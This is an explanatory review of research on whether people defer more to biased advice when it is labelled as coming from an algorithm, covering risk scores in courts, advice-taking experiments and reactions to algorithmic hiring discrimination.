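# How the appearance of machine objectivity changes human deference to biased outputs

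## What machine objectivity means and how deference is measured

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score. The score is a risk assessment tool's estimate of the chance of an outcome such as rearrest or a missed court date, based on recorded facts like age and criminal history. The judge may ignore it. Suppose the judge thinks a high score is wrong and releases the defendant, who then commits a crime. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes at length the legal scholar Harry Surden, who used this case to argue that adopting the score is safer for the judge, because the judge can always point to it.

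Caseworkers, doctors, recruiters and civil servants all have to decide how far to follow a machine's recommendation. Critics fear that people treat an output as neutral because a machine produced it, and that this makes a biased output harder to resist than the same bias from a colleague. One name they use for this is "math washing". Their fear combines a claim about belief with a claim about behaviour, and either could be true without the other. Deferring to a machine means moving a decision towards its recommendation, or leaving a decision unchanged, because the recommendation came from a machine. People can do this without believing the machine is neutral.

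### Trust in rules that exclude judgment

*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces one source of this trust to the scientific atlases of the nineteenth century. Earlier atlas makers had chosen or drawn a "typical" specimen and taken pride in the judgment this required. Their successors came to see such judgment as a temptation, and used photographs and self-recording instruments to restrain it. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity, in which a result counts as objective because no person's interpretation entered into it. Machines, in their phrase, offered "freedom from will". The camera appealed to scientists because it seemed to remove human intervention, even though, as Daston and Galison point out, many paintings resembled their subjects more closely than early photographs did, if only because painters used colour.

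The historian Theodore Porter found the same ideal in government. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and the article "Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity" (1996), he argued that people insist on impersonal rules where they distrust one another. One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as competition, attacked the Corps's figures in congressional hearings, so the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail. When the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, later both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their cost-benefit methods gave contradictory answers.

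Both agencies followed rules, so following rules cannot be enough to make an answer right or fair. Schenk (2025) argues in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* that software for predicting reoffending can be fully objective in the mechanical sense, because it always gives the same output for the same input, and still discriminate against people of colour or predict badly.

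Apparent objectivity is the impression that an output is impartial and rule-bound because a machine produced it, whether or not it is. Even a rule-bound tool contains human judgments that someone else made earlier. For example, a tool that predicts rearrest produces a probability, and someone has to decide whether a 20% or a 45% chance counts as "high risk". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes that choice as normative, not empirical. A judge who reads "high risk" in the file doesn't see the choice behind the label.

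Psychologists study this impression as a mental habit of individuals. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, named it the machine heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people apply quickly and with little thought. According to the summary of Sundar's account in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022), a cue that a machine is at work leads people to assume that the work is objective and free of ideology. *Machine heuristic*, a 2024 article from Pennsylvania State University, turned the idea into a seven-item questionnaire scale after three surveys with 1,129 respondents in total.

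People differ in how strongly they hold this belief, so a machine label should affect some of them and not others. Penn State reported such a pattern in a study by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim of people's willingness to share private information. Whether a travel agent was a machine or a human made no difference to people who did not hold the belief. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish the favourable belief that machines are more precise than people from the unfavourable belief that machines cannot make nuanced judgments. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults either human or AI fact-checkers and found that trust depended on how strongly the interface had triggered the favourable belief.

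### Two senses of bias

Outputs have a directional bias if they systematically err in one direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an example from a comparison of judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that scores defendants on nine factors. The tool wrongly predicted reoffending more often than the judges did, which suggests that its cash bail recommendations were harsher than necessary.

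An output has a group bias if it treats groups unequally without justification. A tool that scores women as if they were men can overstate women's risk of reoffending, according to the same review, even though leaving gender out of the formula seems neutral.

Group bias is the harder of the two to establish, because reasonable measures of it conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of flagged people go on to reoffend, so a flag means the same thing. Yet the tool wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. This conflict is general, because no realistic tool can satisfy every fairness measure at once unless groups reoffend at the same rate. Whether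 people "followed a biased score" can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses. Experimenters avoid this problem by building a known bias into the advice.

### Five reasons to follow a machine

The judge in Surden's example might follow the score because they believe it is accurate, since its makers fitted it to far more cases than one judge can remember. Or the judge might believe it is impartial, unaffected by the dislikes, moods and politics that sway people. Only this belief in impartiality is apparent objectivity in the strict sense. Evidence against one belief may leave the other intact. If the judge learns that the tool misses half of all reoffenders, they have reason to doubt its accuracy, but it may still be impartial.

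Following a recommendation also saves effort, whether it comes from a person or a machine. In one older study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Researchers call it automation bias when a person follows an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. This can happen because an official is tired, or because an alert official overrates the tool.

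Surden explains this deference as cover against blame, a motive that also appears outside the courts. Ozer and colleagues cite a report in *The New Yorker* in which a school therapist, worried about liability, doubted that he would overrule an AI system that had flagged a student as a suicide risk. To test whether following an algorithm protects people from blame, they asked two samples of Americans, about 2,800 people in total, to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Readers blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm (by about 9% of the blame scale) or going against it (about 6%) than for deciding alone. Neither difference was significant in a further sample.

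The algorithm did not reduce the public's blame of the judge. Judges may not know this, and officials who expect blame will act on that expectation. A survey of the public therefore cannot rule out that officials defer to algorithms to avoid blame.

Finally, the reasons a machine gives may persuade a reader to accept its recommendation. This can happen with a chatbot but not with a bare score, which comes without reasons. The reader might have found the same reasons just as convincing from a colleague.

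Some of these motives should produce different patterns of deference. People who defer to save effort should defer more as their caseload grows. Those who defer to protect themselves from blame should do so more when the score enters a public record, and those persuaded by the output itself should still defer when any mention of a machine is removed. Belief in accuracy is much harder to separate from belief in impartiality, because a machine label can raise both.

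Most questionnaires combine belief in a machine's impartiality with belief in its accuracy. Wischnewski and Krämer recruited 477 people to read a short article on gender-neutral language in Germany. A person had written it, but the byline credited either a journalist or a news algorithm. Readers who thought well of machines trusted the article more under the algorithm's byline. The researchers measured how well readers thought of machines by averaging their agreement with four statements, which described a machine's work as objective, unbiased, error-free and accurate. Answers to the four were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. By the usual standards that justifies the averaging, but the average cannot be used to tell whether belief in impartiality or belief in accuracy explains the added trust.

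*Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), an experiment on video recommendations, combined statements about machines' objectivity, ethical decisions and harmlessness into one "trust in machine" score. The score's alpha was only 0.56, so it hardly measures any single belief. The 2024 scale article is more useful here because it treats "expert" and "fair" as separate sets of labels that people apply to machines.

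### Putting numbers on deference

Where the answer is a quantity, such as a forecast or a percentage risk, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A person who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 40 units, a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so the measure misses every case in which the person and the machine make the same mistake.

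A high weight is not a fault in itself. Suppose that neither person nor machine leans in any direction and that their errors are independent. The weight that minimises the expected squared error is then

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$ are the variances of the person's and the machine's errors. An equally good machine deserves 0.5, and one with a quarter of the person's error variance deserves 0.8. Directional bias changes the calculation, because the final estimate inherits the bias multiplied by the weight. Advice that runs 40 units too high, at a weight of 0.5, pushes the result up by 20.

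For yes/no answers, the corresponding measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person changes an answer to match the adviser's. If a person and a tool disagree on 60 cases out of 200, and the person changes 15 of those answers to match the tool, the switch rate is 15/60, or 25%. Dividing by all cases instead would make deference look smaller. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study whose participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. If that figure covers all cases, and participants disagreed with the algorithm in a fifth of them, the switch rate was 35%.

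Courts and agencies rarely record what an official would have decided without seeing the score, so researchers in the field measure the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that officials depart from in their final decisions. In the first randomised field trial of a pretrial tool, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, an override rate of 30%. That 70% includes many decisions the judges would have reached unaided, so measuring the tool's effect requires a comparison group of judges who don't see the score. If decisions in that group had matched the recommendations 65% of the time, the tool would account for only five percentage points of the agreement.

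The label effect is how much more people defer to advice when told it comes from a machine than when told the same advice comes from a person. If people give a forecast a weight of 0.45 when it is attributed to an algorithm and 0.35 when it is attributed to an expert, the label effect is 0.10. When the forecast is 40 units too high, the algorithm label adds 4 units of error. Researchers call a positive label effect algorithm appreciation and a negative one algorithm aversion, and Wischnewski and Krämer describe evidence for both.

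### When overriding helps

None of these measures shows whether an official was right to resist. For a yes/no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same, simple arithmetic gives a test. Reversing a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision, and reversing a correct one removes one. If an official overrides $k$ recommendations, and a share $q$ of those were wrong, the net change in correct decisions is

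$$qk - (1-q)k = (2q-1)k$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than one half, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

The rule is more demanding than it may look. Suppose a tool is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, and an official overrides 100 of its recommendations, 40 of which were wrong. The official is good at spotting errors, since only 20% of randomly chosen recommendations would be wrong. But the number of correct decisions still falls to 780, because the official fixed 40 and spoiled 60. If 60 of the 100 recommendations had been wrong, it would have risen to 820.

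The threshold for overriding a recommendation changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly detaining someone, overriding recommendations to detain reduces overall harm only when more than three quarters of them are wrong, while overriding recommendations to release does so once more than a quarter are wrong.

Researchers can seldom observe $q$ directly in real data. When a judge jails a defendant whom the tool would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem. Researchers work around it by, for example, comparing lenient and strict judges who are assigned cases at random. The rule also covers only accuracy, so a set of overrides can pass it and still widen a gap between groups.

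### What a clean test needs

To test the critics' fear, an experimenter should give every participant the same advice, with a known bias, and change only whether it is attributed to a machine or a person. The advice must be biased because giving more weight to good advice may simply improve decisions. Identical wording holds the arguments and reading effort constant, and private answers reduce participants' need to protect themselves from blame.

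The experimenter must measure how neutral participants think the adviser is separately from how competent they think it is. Varying the two beliefs would be better still, for instance by telling everyone that the human and the machine have the same record of accuracy. Schenk's survey experiment with 793 students in Switzerland suggests that such separation is feasible. It treated mechanical objectivity and the capacity for empathy as separate influences, and both affected how permissible students found AI as a judge in criminal courts. However, the experiment measured opinions about AI, not decisions made on its advice.

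If the machine label makes people rate an adviser as more neutral, and those who think the adviser is neutral follow its biased advice more than others who rate it equally competent, apparent objectivity is the most likely explanation. If deference depends only on the competence ratings, participants trusted the machine because they thought it was an expert.

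## The same advice labelled as human or as machine

Many studies have given people the same advice and changed only whether it was labelled as human or machine. In the best-known one, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph, who weighed 164 pounds. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the estimate was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate under the algorithm label and 30% under the human label. Someone who first guessed 200 pounds would have ended near 183 with the algorithm label and near 189 with the human one.

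### Weights, pop songs and blind dates

Logg and her co-authors ran six experiments of this kind, and the result held in tasks that look much less mathematical. In one, people forecast where ten songs would place on the next Billboard Hot 100 chart. In another, they read a description of a stranger, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the stranger would find the date. The advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers and was the same under both labels.

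| Task | People | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight (human label: average of past participants) | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Predict a stranger's romantic interest | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Guess a man's weight (human label: one other participant) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

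Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating task to 119 researchers, most of whom they reached through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 0.14 less weight than the human advisers.

Logg and colleagues asked 226 participants to define an algorithm. The largest group, 42%, described mathematics or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. One person wrote that an algorithm should "yield the same result for the same input exactly and consistently", which is very close to mechanical objectivity. So people associated the word with rule-bound work, but the experimenters did not ask whether they also thought an algorithm was impartial. A wish for accurate arithmetic would explain the extra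 weight given to algorithmic advice just as well as a belief in impartiality.

People can favour advice labelled as an algorithm's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen participant and the algorithm's advice was an average from 314 participants. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for the human advice and close to 1 for the algorithm's. People gave them 0.24 and 0.34 respectively, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the weight its advice deserved.

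### Where the preference weakens

A judge with a risk score usually weighs it against their own reading of the file rather than a colleague's opinion, and people rate their own opinions highly. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people who had to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before making any estimate, each person chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Most people still chose the algorithm over themselves, but label experiments that compare a machine with another person probably overstate how readily people give up their own views.

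The preference for advice labelled as algorithmic was weaker still among experienced professionals. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 people online and to 70 Americans who worked in national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The questions included whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of the online participants. The two groups also differed in age and sex (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so expertise may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result is a reason not to infer how officials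 behave from an online sample.

Participants in these experiments also never learned how well the algorithm had done. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who popularized the phrase "algorithm aversion", found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their own result, because Dietvorst's participants had either preferred the algorithm or been indifferent before they saw any mistakes. This appreciation of algorithms is a first impression, but in many jobs it lasts because nobody ever finds out whether the advice was right.

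### Hard questions and wrong advice

The advice in Logg's experiments was mostly good, so following it mostly helped. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used a task that let them control both its difficulty and the error in the advice. In three experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The easy pictures were enlarged corners of the hard ones, and the true counts ranged from 15 to 5,000. The advice came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

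In the first experiment the advice was always correct. People gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and a further 0.04 or so on hard pictures. Those who saw the algorithm label also spent less time on later questions and felt more confident in their own first guesses. In the second experiment each person saw both labels, and the effect came almost entirely from the hard pictures. Officials presumably feel they need advice most in difficult cases, so this pattern would matter if it carried over to their work.

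In the third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice exactly twice the true number, a crude directional bias that participants partly noticed. Participants gave bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). Even so, estimates from the researchers' statistical model imply that doubled advice still received at least 0.06 more weight under the algorithm label, and about 0.04 on top of that for hard pictures.

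Suppose the crowd numbers 1,000, a participant first guesses 600, and the advice is 2,000. An extra 0.06 of weight raises the final answer by 84 people, which is small compared with the shift that the bad advice causes under either label. A subtle bias would also be much harder to notice than a doubled count, so the extra penalty for the machine may be smaller in that case.

### Tasks where people prefer a person

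Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) showed in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people's perception of a task affects how much they rely on algorithms. Describing a task as quantifiable increased their reliance. "Objective" in this sense means measurable, which is different from impartial. Arrests, for example, are easy to count even where police patrol some neighbourhoods far more than others. An agency that presents a decision as a matter of numbers may therefore increase deference to a tool without giving anyone a reason to think the tool is fair.

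Two meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that Logg's choice of tasks favoured the algorithm. Both express their results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In Logg's first weight-guessing task, *d* was 0.42 in the algorithm's favour. A meta-analysis of marketing research found a slight average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). The other, in *Psychological Bulletin*, found that people favoured AI only where they saw it as more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Where either condition failed, people were averse to AI (*d* = −0.50). If answers varied as much as in the weight-guessing task, a *d* of −0.50 would mean that people gave the machine's advice roughly 0.18 less weight than a human's.

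These averages cover different tasks and measures, so they don't refute Logg. Guessing weights and counting crowds satisfy both conditions in the *Psychological Bulletin* review. The dating task does too, because its participants were predicting a stranger's tastes and didn't need an adviser who understood their own. The averages do rule out a general claim that people defer to whatever a machine produces. In bail, child protection and medical treatment, many people want someone to look at the individual case, so the review's conditions would lead us to expect aversion unless the official cares only about the forecast.

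### Preferring one adviser and following both

Much of this literature asks people which adviser they would prefer, but their answers are a poor guide to whose advice they follow. In 2026 Andreas Kappes and colleagues reported investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, who preferred human advisers but changed their investments just as much on an AI's advice. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), called the finding a paradox because disliking AI did not stop it from influencing people's financial decisions.

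Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster written with Kappes, describes two earlier experiments that used an investment game, one with 138 people and one with 578. Participants decided how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They did this 26 or 32 times, with rewards that depended on their choices. On a preference scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the first group averaged 57. Their average weight on advice was 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. People with strong preferences followed their preferred adviser somewhat more, but few had preferences strong enough for this to matter much.

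The investors gave equal weight to advice labelled as human or AI, which only partly supports the critics' fear. The AI label did not make the advice more persuasive, but a biased AI adviser would have swayed these investors as much as an equally biased human, despite their stated distrust of AI.

Other studies of advice about money also find a gap between opinion and action, but not always in the same direction. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often, yet most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser freely. The two advisers wrote different recommendations, so participants may have found ChatGPT's better once they read them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026)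 reports the reverse gap. Participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. They judged the chatbots more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ between the three conditions.

Some investors give less weight to an opinion when it comes from a machine. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans in an experiment preferred human analysts' predictions for the S&P 500 share index. Adding a person can also increase an AI's influence. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) covers field and online experiments with one of Germany's largest savings banks. According to HEC Paris, whose researchers took part, customers followed AI advice more closely when a banker acted as gatekeeper than when they received it from the AI alone. This suggests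 that putting a banker between customers and the AI would do more to make them accept a biased recommendation than advertising the AI as neutral.

### Crossing the true source with the label

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) varied both the label and the true source of biased advice in one experiment.

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people a series of arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "sad" for 53% of all the arrays. They then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new arrays. A version trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the network had not started with a bias of its own.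 But human judgments of such brief displays are noisy, and a network that finds little reliable pattern in noisy labels can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. A second group of 50 people, who studied the first group's answers, chose "sad" about 55% of the time, so they did not amplify the bias as the network had.

Four new groups of 50 then judged 300 arrays each. On every trial, a participant answered, saw an adviser's answer to the same array, and could then switch answers. The adviser's answers came either from the network or from the second group of people. The experimenters attributed them either to "an AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task" or to another participant who had already done it. Two of the four groups were therefore misled about who was advising them.

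| True source of the answers | Label participants saw | Switch rate | Learned bias (rise in "sad" answers over baseline, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.72% | 6.4 |
| Humans | AI | 31.84% | 2.5 |
| AI | Human | 16.84% | 3.9 |
| Humans | Human | 11.27% | 0.9 |

The switch rates depended far more on the label than on the true source. The AI label raised the rate by 15.9 points for answers that came from the AI. For answers that came from people, it raised the rate by 20.6 points, almost tripling it. The average label effect was about 18 points. Varying the true source while holding the label fixed changed the rate by 0.9 points under the AI label and 5.6 under the human label, or about 3 on average. Both effects were statistically significant.

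The network's accuracy can't justify much of this. Measured against the true mix of faces, the network was right 66% of the time and the first group of people 63%, so someone of average ability would have gained about three percentage points by copying the network on every trial.

Glickman and Sharot were more interested in whether participants picked up the adviser's bias than in whether they switched their answers. To test this, they looked at participants' own first answers, given before the adviser's answer appeared. Among those who knew they were seeing an AI's answers, the share of "sad" responses rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Among those who saw human answers under a human label, the share did not change detectably.

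The group averages in the last column of the table differ more by true source (about 3.5 points) than by label (about 2). Averaged over the whole experiment, only the effect of the source was statistically significant. The label's effect emerged over time, because bias grew faster in the groups who saw the AI label. The larger effect of the source makes sense if people learn from the pattern in the answers. The network's 65% was a stronger and steadier pattern than the human group's 55%, and participants could learn it even when they thought the answers came from a person. A false human label reduced the bias people picked up from the AI but did not prevent it. Human answers made participants more biased only when labelled as AI, with "sad" responses rising from 49% in the first block to 55% in the last.

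People may also fail to notice this kind of influence. In a later experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one always correct, one that ran about 25 points too high on average, and one with random errors of about the same size. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. Their estimates still drifted upwards with the biased algorithm, from 0.6 points too high to 2.7, and became more accurate with the correct one. Afterwards, they rated the accurate algorithm as more influential than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally. That calculation put a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale, so its finding of equal influence is open to some dispute. All three algorithms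 were labelled as AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more alert to a biased human.

### Competence or neutrality

Critics would predict the 18-point label effect on biased answers, but apparent objectivity may not be the cause. The labels also implied different levels of skill. "An AI algorithm that was trained to perform the task" sounds like a specialist, while "another participant who already performed the task" sounds like someone no better than oneself. Glickman and Sharot suggest that participants may have thought the AI was better at the task, in which case learning from it would be reasonable even though it led to bias. Logg's airline experiment supports this explanation. Its participants were told that the algorithm was a sophisticated model built by experienced analysts, and they had more confidence in the accuracy of its estimate than in their own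 or another person's.

Impartiality matters little in these tasks, because people have no obvious reason to suspect a stranger of bias about happy faces or the size of a crowd. Believing that machines are free of prejudice could hardly make their answers more attractive, so belief in their competence better explains most of the label effects described here. Some researchers favour objectivity as the explanation. In experiments at Georgia Tech, people liked a humanlike artificial agent better but listened more to a robotic one, which the researcher, Scott-Sharoni, attributed to a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. However, both agents were machines, and a robotic manner could suggest competence as easily as fairness.

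Prejudice may influence decisions about people, such as those made by clinicians and Dutch civil servants in other experiments that presented advice under both labels. Glickman and Sharot's experiment on social judgment used pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. White men appeared in 85% of them. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, and they chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward. In a comparison group who looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure fell by about one percentage point. AI output can therefore shift judgments about social groups too. But nobody saw the same pictures credited to a human photographer, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing that a machine had made them added to the effect.

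## Unequal hiring outcomes blamed on a person or on an algorithm

Many job applicants suspect recruiters of prejudice, so hiring is a better setting for studying apparent objectivity than the estimation tasks were. In most of the experiments below, people read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm, then rated how biased it was, how angry it made them, or how much they trusted the decision-maker. Someone can see less bias in an algorithm's decision without being more likely to obey it, and can clearly recognize bias without feeling much outrage.

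### An audit finds that women get fewer stars

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based the main scenario in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* on a real case. Amazon had developed software that rated job applications and marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the software and said it had never used it on applicants.

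In the scenario, an outside audit finds that the technology company AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers, although many apply. Every application first gets one to five stars, and only those with the most stars reach the hiring committee. Some participants read that a human resources specialist awarded the stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm did. Both groups read that the screener systematically gave women fewer stars than men.

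| Average agreement, from 0 to 100 | Specialist | Algorithm | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screener discriminated against women | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| The screener was objective | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| The screener was prejudiced | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| The discrimination outraged me | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |

The first three rows come from 230 Americans and the last from another 770. Most people recognised the discrimination in both versions, but they rated the algorithm as twice as objective as the specialist, even though an audit had just found that it treated women worse. This rating is close to a measure of apparent objectivity in the strict sense, but it averaged agreement with three statements: that the screener was data-driven, relied on facts, and was unaffected by personal opinions. Only the last is about impartiality, so a participant could reasonably think that the algorithm used data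 and was also unfair.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) also found that people were less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for members of stigmatised groups as well as for the general population. Bonezzi and Ostinelli suggest that people believe an algorithm applies its rules without regard to individual characteristics, and so conclude that it treats everyone equally and is unlikely to be biased.

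The Amazon case shows the flaw in this reasoning. A rule that deducts points for the word "women's" applies to every CV in the same way, but almost all the people who lose points are women. Bigman and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which software penalises female applicants because women have left the company more often than men. If those women left because the workplace was sexist, the software counts the company's past treatment of women against new female applicants.

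People who believe a process is fair also interpret its result differently. If they think the screening was fair and women still did badly, the obvious remaining explanation is that the women were less qualified. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people who saw less bias in algorithmic decisions became more likely to endorse the stereotypes behind the disparity and less willing to act against it. An earlier version of the paper by Bigman and colleagues reported a similar effect for racial stereotypes, though that experiment is not among the eight studies in the final version.

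This effect on stereotypes is the hiring result that comes closest to deference. The reader accepts the algorithm's unfavorable assessment of a group and may use it in decisions that involve no algorithm.

### Less outrage, and less liability for the company

The outrage result has more evidence behind it than the others. Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies with more than 3,900 participants, plus several replications. Their first attempt to measure outrage, with 240 people, did not produce a statistically significant result (*p* = 0.098), so they registered a plan to recruit about 800 in total and then found the effect. Collecting more data after a nearly significant result can produce false positives, but the effect was in the same direction in five replications covering race, age and gender discrimination. It was smallest (*d* = 0.26) in the largest replication, which had 1,503 participants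 chosen to resemble the British population.

The six comparisons have an average effect size of about 0.35, weighted by sample size. This means a randomly chosen person who read about the human would be more outraged than a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm about 60% of the time. The difference is modest, and people who read about the algorithm still rated their outrage at 61 out of 100.

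Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they don't think an algorithm can dislike women. In the study of 770 people, the algorithm produced 12.3 points less outrage than the specialist. When the researchers compared participants who attributed the same amount of prejudice to the screener, the difference disappeared. This alone is weak evidence that seeing less prejudice reduces outrage, because people who were less angry for some other reason might have rated the algorithm as less prejudiced.

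In a further experiment that varied the apparent prejudice directly, participants were more outraged at a discriminatory algorithm when male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had written it. This result helps to distinguish Bigman's explanation from Bonezzi and Ostinelli's. If people excused algorithms only because algorithms apply the same rules to everyone, the programmers' attitudes should have made little difference. But the programmers' reputation may also have led participants to doubt the rules, so the experiment doesn't exclude Bonezzi and Ostinelli's explanation.

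People also gave companies less credit when an algorithm, rather than an employee, had reduced gender inequality. Participants probably saw no intention behind the algorithm's results, good or bad. If they had just thought well of machines, they should have praised the algorithm more.

Knowledge of the technology did not remove the effect. Bigman and colleagues surveyed more than 150 employees of Norwegian technology firms, and even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. This was the only one of the eight studies they had not preregistered.

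In the final study, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. This seems to conflict with the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, in which an algorithm's advice did not reduce blame for a judge, but their judge made the final decision, and the harm was a death nobody had intended. At AeonTech, the algorithm itself rated the women, and people's view of discrimination depends heavily on whether they think somebody meant it. A company that replaces a prejudiced recruiter with software that rejects the same women may therefore face less anger and a more sympathetic jury.

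### Less biased and less trusted

Most people don't want algorithms to judge them, which may be surprising if they think algorithms are fairer. The earlier version of Bigman and colleagues' paper analysed a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 2,090 American adults read about employers who would let a computer program score and rank applicants without human involvement. About 76% said they would not apply for such a job. Among the 498 who would, the most common reason (43%) was that the program would be fairer or less biased. Fewer than 2% of the 1,578 who would not apply mentioned fairness or bias.

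*Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) also found, in four experiments with 3,121 people, that participants saw algorithms as less biased than human decision-makers but trusted them less. In the first, 640 people imagined that either a human team or an algorithm had decided the size of their loan or annual bonus. They were also less satisfied with how the algorithm had decided. In another, 1,280 people imagined that a bank had approved or refused them a loan, and were told whether the outcome was fair. The same pattern of perceived bias and trust appeared, even when the refusal was described as unfair.

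Demirdag calls this "bias tolerance" and writes that people acknowledge human bias but disregard it. "Disregard" seems too strong, because people who saw more bias in a decision-maker trusted that decision-maker less in every experiment where the analysis tested the link. In the first experiment, people saw more bias in humans than in algorithms, which reduced humans' advantage in trust by about a fifth. People still trusted humans more because they valued something else about them more than they minded the bias.

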